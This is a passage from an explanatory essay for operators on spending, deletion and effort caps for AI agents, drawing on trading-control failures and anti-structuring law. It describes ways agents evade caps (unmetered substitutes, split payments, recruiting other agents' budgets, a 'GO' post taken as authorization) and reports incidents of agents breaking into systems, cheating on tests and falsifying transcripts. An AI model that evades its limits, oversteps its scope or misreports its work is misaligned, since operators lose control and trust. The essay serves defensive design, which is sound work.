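| Citigroup sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |
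| Citigroup lost | $48 million |

The order produced 711 warnings in a single window, which displayed 18 lines at a time. The trader was able to dismiss most of them without scrolling down. A second window then showed the total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

Missing data had made the mistake harder to see. The trader had checked a field that normally shows the value of the sale, but the price feed had failed and the system had used a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked right. The missing data also removed the total from the warning about the sale's overall size.

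The hard blocks applied to each stock separately, at $2 billion or 200 million shares. The 291 orders that passed averaged about $670 million. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total since 2013, and the FCA concluded that a similar block in London would have stopped the whole sale. An agent with a limit on each purchase but none on its total spending has the same gap.

Slow execution limited the loss. The trader had chosen an algorithm that spread the sale over the day, so Citigroup had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion when the trader noticed the error and cancelled the order 14 minutes later. One monitoring team, which was covering for colleagues on leave, didn't escalate 284 alerts about large orders. Another emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

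The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it another £33.9 million (PRA *Final Notice*, 2024).

### When approval becomes routine

Citigroup's traders had grown used to these warnings. After a smaller incident in 2020, a trader said the warning window often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits, according to the PRA. Internal reviews that year also found that in parts of the equities business, nobody was monitoring how traders overrode warnings. In Anthropic's study of people approving an agent's commands, testers similarly caught fewer dangerous commands as the session went on.

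An operator can estimate how much review work a cap will create before setting it. Suppose a company runs 1,000 tasks a day and each approval request takes three minutes to consider properly. A cap at the 99th percentile of normal use would produce about 10 requests a day, or half an hour of work. A cap at the 90th percentile would produce 100 requests and take five hours, and the reviewer would probably stop reading them. The operator would do better to raise the cap or let software settle the simple cases.

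Each request should show the total cost, the normal range for that task, and what will happen if the reviewer refuses. Putting the largest risks first also helps. One of Citigroup's older monitoring tools didn't rank its alerts, so staff worked through them in sequence regardless of size.

### Who may raise a limit

Sometimes the task is legitimate and the cap is too low. Under the market access rule, a broker may raise a threshold that has blocked an order, but must follow its supervisory procedures and record the reasons. Only the broker may make the change. The SEC reasoned that a customer who controlled the limits would in effect be policing itself, and the same reasoning applies at least as strongly to an agent. Ideally, the person who approves an increase shouldn't be the one waiting for the agent to finish.

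The software should enforce the approval requirement for changing a limit, because people may not know about it. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup traders changed a size limit in one quoting system about 985 times without the required approval, and 31 of those changes were increases. According to the PRA, the traders did not know they needed approval.

An increase should also expire. In March 2020, Citigroup loosened a control that suspended trading in a stock when its price moved too far. It raised the limit from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and didn't review the new limit until after the mistaken sale more than two years later. The FCA found that the old setting would have suspended more of the orders.

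Raising a limit shouldn't reset the count of what an agent has already spent. If an agent has spent its whole $10 and someone raises the cap to $15, it should have $5 left, not $15. Redpanda keeps the count when someone edits a budget. It also keeps the count when someone deletes and recreates an agent's own budget, provided the company has a default budget.

Automatic refills remove the limit. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent*, reports that Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, discovered that a weekend coding session had cost him $1,000. The charge had gone automatically to a card set to pay in steps of $1,000. Churchill (2026), in *The token wallet that refilled itself*, argues that such a refill removes the one signal that would have stopped the agent, an empty wallet.

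If a budget resets every day, a task that lasts longer than a day can spend more after each reset. Once a task has reached its cap, someone should have to approve its restart, even after the budget resets.

That person needs to know whether the agent is making progress, which the amount spent doesn't show. Churchill says that at his company, other models check samples of running jobs and stop those that keep repeating work without getting anywhere new. He reports no results for this practice. Even a short summary of the agent's recent progress would make the person's decision easier.

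### How far the comparison with trading goes

Agents and trading programs can both act faster than people can respond, so the case for automatic checks before each action carries over well, as does the need for a limit on the total. The comparison is weaker when it comes to measuring actions and checking them all. Every order has a price and a quantity, and a broker can check every order just before it leaves for the exchange. An agent's emails and deletions have no obvious price, and the agent may have several ways to send or delete something.

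Trading mistakes are also partly reversible. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions, and Citigroup lost about 3% of what it sold. A company can't take back a customer list that its agent has published. Stopping an agent also often leaves work half-finished, whereas rejecting an order usually doesn't.

Both cases are failures that regulators chose to punish. They show how limits break down, but not how many mistakes limits catch.

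### A test drill

The absence of problems doesn't show that a cap works. In January 2021, Citigroup switched off a redundant check, and a software bug also disabled its control on duplicate orders. That May, the firm sent out 1,066,493 orders for a single stock, at about 600 a second. Its monitoring teams saw no alert, because the alert depended on the disabled control, and the exchange noticed the orders first. The PRA criticized the firm for testing each system separately instead of following orders through all of them.

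The drill should therefore trip each cap on purpose, through the same chain of controls that the agent uses:

1. Set up a test account with a small budget and the normal controls.
2. Run a simple script that keeps acting after a refusal and ignores requests to stop. A model might cooperate, which would hide a weak control.
3. Record when true use passes the cap, when a person receives the alert, and when the last action succeeds.
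4. Wait for the final bill, then work out the delay and the overshoot.
5. Remove the test data, keys and machines. In October 2011, a Knight trading desk kept using data from a weekend test when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million.

| Cap | How to trip it | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Model spending | Make calls until the gateway refuses | Dollars over the cap |
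| Purchases | Make two at once that fit the budget only separately | Whether both go through |
| Servers | Start one too many, then stop the script | Extra machines, and charges after the stop |
| Credentials | Give the script a test key it shouldn't hold | Time until the key stops working |
| Deletions | Delete test records in small batches | Records deleted beyond the cap |
| Approvals | Add a clearly wrong request to a normal day's list | Whether the reviewer refuses it |

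The operator should repeat the drill with the spending data unavailable, and again on a holiday, since Citigroup's mistaken sale happened on one. The market access rule requires a review at least once a year. Agent software changes much more often, so it makes sense to run the drill after every major update.

The operator can use the drill's results to set the cap. Suppose the operator can tolerate losing $100, the agent can spend at most $5 a minute, the delay measured in the drill is four minutes, and leftover commitments could cost $12. The overshoot could reach $32, so the cap should be $68. If the delay is 25 minutes, the overshoot could reach $137, and no cap would be low enough until the operator shortens the delay or slows the agent's spending.

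## How agents can get around a cap

A drill tests a cap with a script that keeps using the same resource after a refusal. A real agent may look for another way to finish its task. If it finds one, its metered use stays within the cap and looks normal, but its total use may be as high as it would have been without a cap.

### The substitution argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

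1. Something pushes the agent to finish its task.
2. The cap allows less of a counted resource than the task needs.
3. The agent can reach an uncounted resource that does the same job.
4. Therefore, the agent's effort shifts to the uncounted resource.

Suppose a task needs 100 units of compute and the operator caps the agent's cloud account at 40. The agent uses 40 units from the account and runs the other 60 on an unmetered cluster of computers that several teams share. The operator's records show a 60% drop in compute use, but the agent still used 100 units.

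The cap can even increase total use. If the cluster needs $k$ units to do the work of one unit on the account, a task that needs $n$ units under a cap of $C$ will use

$$C + k(n - C)$$

If $k$ is 1.5, the total is 40 + 90 = 130 units. Lowering the cap to 20 would raise the total to 140, even though the recorded figure would fall from 40 to 20. The operator would also see less of what the agent does, because the alarms cover only the account.

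The agent doesn't have to intend any of this. A simple scheduling program that submits each job to the account first, and to the cluster if the account rejects it, would split the work the same way without any information about the cap or the reason for it.

Selection can produce the same result. If two of ten versions of an agent happen to use the cluster, only those two will finish the task under the cap. An operator who keeps the versions that finish most often will keep those two. A general instruction not to evade limits may therefore have little effect, because the agent may never think about the limit.

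### How well the premises hold

The push to finish comes largely from training, which rewards completed tasks, and it is stronger in some models than in others. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during hacking tests that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. It then built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Developers can apparently weaken the push, though Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to real systems.

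The argument applies only to tasks that reach their cap, and most never do. A cap set at the 99th percentile of normal needs, for example, affects only 1 task in 100. But the operator most needs the cap to work on those tasks.

Many paid services have free alternatives, though hardly anything can replace the password to a particular payment system. In one of Anthropic's four incidents, Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address. It tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number. When that failed, it found a free email service. A spending cap of zero would not have stopped the agent from getting an email address, because it spent nothing.

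Agents often don't use a substitute even when one is available. In tests by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, most agents didn't take the unauthorized shortcut even when the permitted route couldn't finish the job. Substitution is therefore only a tendency, but an operator who runs thousands of tasks should expect to see it.

### Gaps in the accounting

Each way around a cap uses something that the operator's accounts leave out. The operator can repair the accounts, but every repair costs something.

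| What the accounts leave out | Repair | What the repair costs |
|---|---|---|
| Resources without a meter, such as the shared cluster | Meter them, or block every service that isn't on a permitted list | Upkeep, and delays when a task needs something new |
| Amounts that the agent splits across payments or identities | Add up everything done by or for one task | Work to link accounts, and wrong links that stop innocent tasks |
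| Work that other agents do | Charge it to the task that benefits, or keep agents apart | Tracing who benefits, or losing useful cooperation |
| Costs that arrive later | Count them when the agent takes them on | Estimates, which block good purchases if they are too high |
| Money or services that the agent earns | Count gross spending, and value services at their market price | A profitable agent has to wait for someone to release its income |
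| Help from people | Charge favours to the agent's budget, and let only an independent person raise the limit | Slower work and more records to keep |
| Changes to the meter itself | Keep the meter on a separate system and compare it with the provider's bill | A second set of records, and a comparison that may come late |

For resources without a meter, the wording of the agent's instructions also matters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises organizations that test its models to phrase boundaries as instructions instead of claims. If an agent is told "You have no access to the shared cluster" and then discovers that it can reach the cluster, it has to guess what the operator wanted. The instruction "You should not use the shared cluster" would still apply after that discovery.

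A budget that a task shares with its sub-agents doesn't cover help from agents working on other tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined how agents got such help before and during the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to the first agent.

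Some agents looked for recruits with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that might ruin the recruits' own tasks. The group thus benefited from budget that would have gone unused. About 700 agents joined the attack. If each had had a $10 cap, the group could have spent $7,000 on a joint project without any agent exceeding its limit, unless a fleet-wide cap had also limited the total.

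It is hard to apply a cap to later costs that may never arise. Suppose a service charges $2 to store data and $90 to retrieve it. Under a $10 cap, an agent can store the data, and the $90 is charged to whichever task later retrieves it. Counting the full $92 at the start would prevent this, but it would block the purchase even if nobody ever needed the data. If there is a 5% chance of retrieval, the operator could count $2 plus 5% of $90, or $6.50, and allow the purchase. The cap would then limit average spending, but the total for any one purchase could still reach $92.

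Barter doesn't show up in a money total. An agent might clean up another team's data in return for 60 hours on that team's machines. At a market price of $3 an hour, the agent gains $180 worth of compute without spending or earning any money.

People can also help an agent get around its cap. If a colleague runs a job for the agent on their own account, the agent's meter doesn't record the compute. The operator should still let the agent ask, because it should request a larger budget when the cap is too low. But the answer should come from someone with authority, through a channel that no agent can write to. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the agents' message board, and the first treated this as authorization and continued.

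A separate meter matters because agents sometimes succeed in tampering with records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

### The law on splitting cash deposits

For decades, people have split sums of money to stay below a limit. Since 1970, US banks have had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. These reports help the authorities find money laundering and tax evasion. By the mid-1980s, criminals were dividing large sums into smaller deposits, a practice called *structuring* or *smurfing*, which Congress banned in 1986.

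The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* bans splitting a transaction "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules. It also bans causing a bank to not file a required report or to file a false one. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the structuring accompanies another crime or is part of a pattern of illegal activity worth more than $100,000 in a year.

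Under a separate federal regulation, eCFR's *Aggregation*, all of a bank's domestic branches count as one institution. If the bank knows that several cash transactions on one day are by or for the same person, it must count them as one transaction. Two $6,000 cash deposits for the same person at different branches on the same day can therefore trigger a report.

The count misses deposits of $9,900 made on different days, because it doesn't add them together. Splitting money this way is still illegal if the purpose was to avoid a report, according to *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) by TIGTA, the watchdog that oversees the US tax agency. The government must show that the person split the transactions, knew that banks had to report large ones, and meant to avoid the report. The Supreme Court ruled in 1994 that the government must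 also show the person knew splitting was illegal, but Congress then removed that requirement.

Better counting is easier to apply to agents than the ban, which depends on purpose. An agent's purpose is hard to establish, and the agent may not have one. An operator can add up an agent's payments for as long as the task lasts, so the total includes payments spread over several days. With a complete total, the operator doesn't need to know why the agent made ten small purchases instead of one large one.

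Enforcement of the ban shows the risk of relying on suspicious patterns. TIGTA found that investigators had mainly used patterns of deposits to justify seizing money. Investigators took $17.1 million in 231 cases where the money came from lawful sources. The money was lawful in 91% of the 278 investigations in TIGTA's sample where the source was clear, according to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*. In 54 investigations, owners gave realistic explanations for their deposits, and in 43 of those TIGTA found no evidence that investigators had considered the explanations. An operator who sees many purchases just below a limit should likewise look into them before cutting off the agent.

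Lowering the threshold makes splitting harder but creates more reports. In 2025, US officials ordered some businesses near the Mexican border to report cash-backed money transfers of $200 or more. Six months later, they raised the minimum to $1,000 to reduce the burden on legitimate businesses, according to *FinCEN Expands Southwest Border GTO, Raises Reporting Threshold*. Orrick (2026) summarizes a letter in which lawmakers say that even the $10,000 threshold produced about 21.5 million reports in 2025. They also cite a finding that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4% of such reports.

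### What people do near a threshold

If people adjust amounts to stay below a limit, there should be more amounts than expected just below it and fewer just above. Economists call this *bunching*. Palguta and Pertold (2017) found it after a reform let public bodies choose in advance which companies could bid for contracts below certain values. Contracts clustered just below those values, more strongly for construction and services than for goods. The manipulated contracts were three times as likely to go to anonymous firms, which can hide their owners.

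Secret thresholds may give people less to aim at. Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2023), in *Searching for Smurfs*, looked for bunching below the confidential limits at which a Danish bank reviews transactions. They sorted transactions into bands by size, fitted a smooth curve to the bands far from the limit, and used it to predict the bands nearby. Their measure is

$$\sum_{\text{below}} (n_i - \hat{n}_i) + \sum_{\text{above}} (\hat{n}_i - n_i)$$

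Here $n_i$ is the share of transactions in band $i$ and $\hat{n}_i$ is the share the curve predicts. The first sum is the excess just below the limit, and the second is the shortage just above it.

The method found no evidence of smurfing at the bank. In simulations, it always detected smurfing when launderers had split 0.5% of transactions. At 0.1%, it usually worked with 250,000 transactions but failed with 50,000, so it could have missed small-scale smurfing at the bank.

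An operator could run a similar check on an agent's purchases. Suppose purchases over $50 need approval, and the curve predicts that out of 10,000 purchases, 250 will cost between $45 and $50 and 210 between $50 and $55. If the actual numbers are 400 and 60, there are 150 more purchases than predicted just below the limit and 150 fewer just above it, which together come to 3% of all purchases. But many shops price items at $49, so the operator should compare these figures with purchases from before the limit existed.

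It is probably better to tell the agent its cap and keep the alarm thresholds secret than to hide both. An agent can discover a hidden cap by running into it, and an agent that doesn't know its budget can't plan around it or warn early that it is too small.

### When a cap makes a task impossible

A cap that leaves too little money or compute for a task can contribute to the behaviour the operator wants to prevent, because the agent has no permitted way to succeed.

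A training task at OpenAI in May 2026 came close to this situation. According to OpenAI, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, but a restriction kept it offline, which unintentionally made the task impossible. The agent searched at length for a solution, then tried to get around the restriction but failed.

The pattern reappeared on a larger scale in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. This doesn't prove that impossibility caused the discussion, because agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to join the board, and agents with unsolvable tasks may have kept working for longer.

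Anthropic reports that training tasks that invite or require cheating contribute disproportionately to misconduct. To test this, it trained a model on 80 flawed sets of tasks. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while the same model misbehaved less before this training. But Anthropic chose those tasks because models could cheat on them, so the experiment is better evidence about the effects of rewarding cheating than about the effects of tasks that require it.

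None of the obstacles in these cases was a spending cap. Many of the tests also asked models to hack, with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI found that its usual software and instructions could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. A cap on an ordinary office task would probably cause much less trouble.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reported shortcut rates of 1.9% when the permitted route worked and 17.6% when it didn't, which allow a rough comparison between caps. If these rates applied to 1,000 tasks a day, agents would take about 19 shortcuts a day when the permitted route worked and 176 when it didn't.

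| Tasks that the cap makes impossible | Expected shortcuts per day |
|---|---|
| None | 19 |
| 1% | 21 |
| 10% | 35 |

These numbers are higher than ordinary work would produce, because the study offered agents a tempting shortcut. They still suggest that a cap few tasks reach adds little pressure to take shortcuts, while one that blocks a tenth of all tasks could nearly double the number taken. Anthropic asks its testers to confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle. An operator can similarly check that a task can be finished within its cap by comparing the cap with what past runs of the same task needed, including what they reserved.

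### Letting the agent report failure

An agent that can stop and say that its budget is too small has less reason to look for a way around the cap. Suppose training gives a model a reward of 1 when a task looks complete, $r$ when it honestly reports failure, and 0 otherwise. If an evasion would succeed unnoticed with probability $p$, a model that maximizes its reward will try it when

$$p > r$$

If a model gets no reward for reporting failure, evading a cap is worthwhile whenever it has any chance of success. If reporting failure earns 0.3 and success earns 1, an evasion with a 20% chance of success is no longer worthwhile. But neither is an honest attempt with the same chance, so the model may give up on difficult tasks too soon. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward models for recognizing broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

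*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested whether it helps to give models a way out of a task. The researchers changed the tests in coding tasks to contradict the written instructions and told models to follow the instructions, so a model could pass the tests only by cheating. On the harder set of tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time and o3, another OpenAI model, 49%.

The researchers then let models end a run immediately by submitting a phrase that asked for human help. Cheating fell to 9% for GPT-5 and 12% for o3, while performance on the original, solvable tasks fell relatively little. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller, so operators should test this option with the model they use.

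Under the strict wording of the task, models were already supposed to stop and explain if they found a flawed test. But the software was still set up to have them work for a fixed number of turns, and it kept reporting their failures back to them. Giving GPT-5 an actual way to stop reduced its cheating much more than the strict wording, which had only lowered it from 66% to 54%.

A model can spot a contradictory test by reading it, but an agent may not realize that its budget is too small until most of the money is gone. The operator can help by showing the agent its remaining budget and asking for an estimate of the total cost before it starts. If the agent expects to need 100 units and has 40, someone can raise the cap, reduce the task or cancel it before the agent has spent anything.

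The exit that lets an agent abandon a task also has to work. In the earliest of Anthropic's four incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. It determined that the task was now impossible and tried to abort, but the command failed because the test software was misconfigured. The model then broke into another organization's machine and continued until it ran out of tokens. An operator should therefore test the exit in the drill by giving an agent a task it can't finish within its budget and checking that the agent's report ends the session and reaches a person.

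## Effect caps compared with effort limits

Most operators should probably set both effort limits and effect caps. Trying both on the same runs shows how differently they work.

### The same four runs

Suppose an operator allows each agent 50 turns, $20 for servers and purchases, and 1,000 deleted records. Four agents then do the following:

- **Test repair:** An agent fixes a failing test in four turns and changes one file.
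- **Database deletion:** An agent clearing out test data connects to the wrong database and deletes it with one command. The database held 2 million customer records. The run takes three turns.
- **Proof search:** An agent spends 5,000 turns looking for a mathematical proof and saves it in one file.
- **Network index:** An agent starts another server every 10 turns for 600 turns. Each server commits the operator to $12.

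| Run | Turn limit | Effect caps |
|---|---|---|
| Test repair | Allows it | Allow it |
| Database deletion | Allows it | Block it, if the software counts the records first |
| Proof search | Stops it after 1% of the work | Allow it |
| Network index | Stops it with five servers and $60 committed | Refuse the second server, with $12 committed |

To prevent the deletion, the turn limit would have to be two turns or fewer, which would also stop the test repair. The effect cap works only if the software checks how many records the database holds before it lets the command run, because software that counted commands would record a single deletion.

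The turn limit's main drawback is that it blocks long, harmless work. According to the blogger thezvi's *AI #196*, Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines. A turn limit suited to repairing tests would have ended that work almost immediately. Strict caps on deletions, purchases and permissions need not have interfered with it, although checking such a long proof takes some computing power.

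Effect caps block different useful work than effort limits do. An agent asked to delete 5,000 expired accounts might finish in three turns, well within a turn limit, but a cap of 1,000 deletions would stop it partway. An indexing job that needs ten servers would run into both kinds of limit.

### What each limit requires and misses

| | Effort limit | Effect cap |
|---|---|---|
| Harm it bounds | Model bills, endless loops and harm that takes many steps | Losses of whatever the operator counts |
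| When the signal arrives | As the agent works, whatever it does next | Before the effect if software checks first, otherwise afterwards |
| Ease of measurement | Easy for turns and tokens | Easy for servers, hard for leaks and persuasion |
| Ways around it | Delegating work, or packing more into each turn | Using something the operator doesn't count |
| What the operator must know | How much work the task normally takes | Which effects are dangerous, and how many the task needs |

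An effort limit's biggest advantage is that it can prevent harm nobody thought to measure. If an agent would need 300 turns to find a way into another company's systems, a limit of 50 turns will probably stop it first. But the operator can't tell from the number of turns used so far what the next command will do.

Neither limit requires the operator to know the agent's goal, but an effect cap requires them to understand the area the agent works in. Mateusz's *Bounded AI might be viable* proposes building AI systems with limits on their effects both inside and outside a chosen domain, with stricter limits outside because people usually have less control there. The larger or more uncertain the possible effects, the more confident people should be that they can interrupt the system in time.

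Mateusz concedes that this rules out domains with large, poorly understood risks, such as automating AI safety research as a whole. An operator there can still limit effort, because they can count turns without knowing what could go wrong.

### Why a token bill measures both

A token bill is both an effect, because it costs the operator money, and a measure of effort, because the provider calculates it from the tokens the model reads and writes. These bills can be large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000.

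An agent's bill can change even if its effort doesn't. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, and a mode that runs 2.5 times as fast costs twice as much, according to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Under a fixed dollar cap, an agent can do only half as much thinking in the fast mode.

The bill is also a poor measure of other effects. If the agent that deleted the database read 10,000 tokens in each of its three turns and wrote very little, its bill would be about 24 cents.

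Combining the cost of thinking with other costs is sometimes useful. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a measure from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The measure is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement, counting the cost of running the model, the computing power for experiments and any human labour. In METR's test, each run could cost up to $10,000.

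For a deployed agent, it is better to cap the token bill separately, because $9,000 of thinking carries different risks from $9,000 of servers.

### How fixed limits loosen

As models improve, an agent can do more within the same limit. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a model. They gave each model a capability score $C$ based on many benchmarks and related it to training compute $F$:

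$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here $k$ is how much extra compute helps, and $b$ is the quality of the algorithms. Among leading models, $b$ rose by about 0.297 a year, and $k$ averaged 0.168. The compute needed to reach a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of

$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

If the same rate applied to running an agent, after two years a fixed compute budget would do what previously took 36 times as much compute. But the estimate is for training, and the yearly factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50, depending on which model family $k$ is taken from.

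*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that models' compute efficiency when running improves about threefold a year. The paper measured how fast the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell for models that anyone can run, then removed the part due to cheaper hardware. On a set of difficult science questions, efficiency improved 3.2-fold a year, or about tenfold over two years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that this is close to an earlier estimate for training, in which the compute required halved every 8.4 months. Tenfold is therefore a more reasonable assumption for an effort limit than 36-fold, although the uncertainty range is about 2-fold to 46-fold.

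Time limits also loosen as models improve. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people spent eight hours trying to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

An agent can also do much more work in one run without help. The usual measure is a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with 50% success. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the horizon of leading models was doubling roughly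 every five months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent runs. METR explains that when agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people. An agent that is three times as fast could do 16 hours of human work in under six hours, within a single unsupervised night.

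Agents do less well on ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons than forecasts based on METR's tests. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. But their success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled from 23% in March, so an effort limit chosen then would have allowed considerably more finished work by October.

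### Do money caps loosen too?

A dollar cap on tokens can loosen faster than a compute limit because hardware gets cheaper and providers compete on price. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, or 25 to 100 over two years. On competition mathematics problems, a model costing 10 cents could match what a $1 model had achieved about three months earlier.

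The cost of a given amount of agent work is still falling. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by 5.2 percentage points on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. For that kind of work, a $10 cap now allows at least as much as a $30 cap did before.

The same cap can also become too tight. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model available rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because newer models are larger and reason for longer. A $10 cap may therefore stop ordinary tasks for an operator who always switches to the most capable model.

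Caps on other effects change less. The table shows roughly what a limit that stays the same for two years would allow.

| Fixed limit | What it allows after two years |
|---|---|
| Compute for running the model | What used to take about 10 times as much |
| Dollars for tokens | What used to cost 25 to 100 times as much |
| Dollars for servers | About twice the computing power, if hardware costs fall 30% a year |
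| Deleted records | The same number of deletions |

A $10 cap on purchases limits the loss to $10 however capable the agent is, and losing 1,000 records is just as bad whichever model deletes them. But effect caps become weaker proxies for how extreme the outcome is as agents improve, because a more capable agent can do more with one server or one password.

Operators should rerun a sample of old tasks whenever they change models. If the 99th percentile of cost per task falls from $4 to $1.30, a cap set at 2.5 times that percentile should fall from $10 to $3.25. If costs have risen, they can decide whether the better results are worth a higher cap.

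### The case for making thinking costly

Limiting how much an agent thinks might make it safer even if compute cost the operator nothing, because an agent that considers fewer plans is less likely to find a strange one that scores well. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* develops this idea for agents whose goals apply to a world that includes their own thinking. If using compute counts against such an agent's goal, it has a reason to stop searching for better plans.

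The post compares this to a machine that sells tickets. Each ticket costs $c$ and shows a random number between 0 and 1. The player can buy as many as they like but can cash in only the highest, which pays the number shown. If the player's best ticket shows $m$, one more ticket will improve on it by an average of $(1-m)^2/2$. The player should stop when this is no more than the price, which means when

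$$m \geq 1 - \sqrt{2c}$$

At a price of 0.02 per ticket, the player should accept the first ticket worth at least 0.8, which takes five tickets on average. At a price of 0.00005, the player should wait for one worth at least 0.99, which takes 100 tickets on average.

If we replace the tickets with plans and the price with the effort of evaluating each plan, the agent settles for a plan that is good enough. It is still maximizing its total payoff, taking that effort into account. This behavior might therefore be more stable than a separate rule to settle for less, because the agent has no obvious reason to change it.

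Suppose the top-scoring 1 in 1,000 plans exploit some flaw in the agent's goal. An agent that accepts any score above 0.8 has a 0.5% chance of choosing one of them. If it accepts only scores above 0.99, the chance is 10%.

Most operators can't change an agent's goal, but they can get a similar effect by setting a hard limit on its effort. The best of five random plans has a 0.5% chance of being strange, and the best of 1,000 has a 63% chance. Drift matters because an agent that becomes ten times as efficient can consider 50 plans within the same limit, which raises the chance from 0.5% to about 5%.

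The argument assumes that dangerous plans are rare and score well, but many accidents don't require such plans. The agent that deleted the customer database, for example, might have checked which database it was using if it had thought a little longer. An effort limit that makes an agent hurry could make such mistakes more common.

### Can a poor measure of thinking still help?

Any practical measure of thinking will have loopholes, but *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* argues that a flawed measure might still protect the rest of an agent's specification, which is everything its designer has written down about how it should behave.

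Suppose an agent is penalized for computation but can avoid the penalty by moving its computation to a machine where nobody counts it. Until it does so, considering each plan still adds to the penalty, so the agent tends to take the first plan that is good enough. If few of the good-enough plans involve moving its computation, it will probably choose an ordinary one. The penalty makes the agent less likely to find any loophole, including the one in how computation is measured.

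This protection weakens over time. If the agent has a 0.5% chance of escaping the penalty on thinking at each decision, the chance that it has escaped is about 5% after 10 decisions and 63% after 200. Once it escapes completely, thinking carries no penalty and the agent goes back to searching as hard as it can. A partial escape makes further escapes more likely, so a small change in the penalty could suddenly change the agent's behaviour.

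It is also difficult to penalise the effort an agent puts into choosing a plan without penalising the effort of carrying it out. A general penalty on compute would favour simple plans, even when a longer calculation would give a much better result. The post presents the idea as a direction for research and says a straightforward version is unlikely to make real agents reliably mild.

### Counting delegated thinking

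The most obvious loophole in an effort limit is delegation. An agent that has to limit its own thinking could build a second agent without that limit. The second agent's tokens are easy to count if the operator's software starts that agent, but other kinds of delegation are harder to count. With 2,000 tokens, an agent could write a program that tests ten million plans on a rented server. It could also pay an outside service for an answer or ask a colleague to work on the problem.

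An effort limit that counts only the agent's own tokens misses any thinking its actions cause elsewhere. Counting all the thinking that results from those actions, however, would include people's thinking about the agent's work. No one has found a clear rule for which thinking to count.

Effect caps can cover part of this gap. The program that tests plans needs a server, and the outside service costs money. If servers cost $0.50 an hour, a $12 cap limits the agent to 24 server-hours of outside search, even if starting the search takes very few tokens. The operator doesn't have to decide whether the agent used the server to plan or to carry out a plan. The cap still wouldn't count free services or help from colleagues.

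### One agent with both kinds of limit

Suppose a company runs an agent from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. to repair faults in its booking software, using Fable 5.2 at the normal speed. In 99% of past runs, the agent took no more than 240 turns, read no more than 1.5 million tokens and wrote no more than 100,000. Those tokens would cost $12 + $4 = $16. The company could set these limits for each night:

| What to limit | Setting | Reason |
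|---|---|---|
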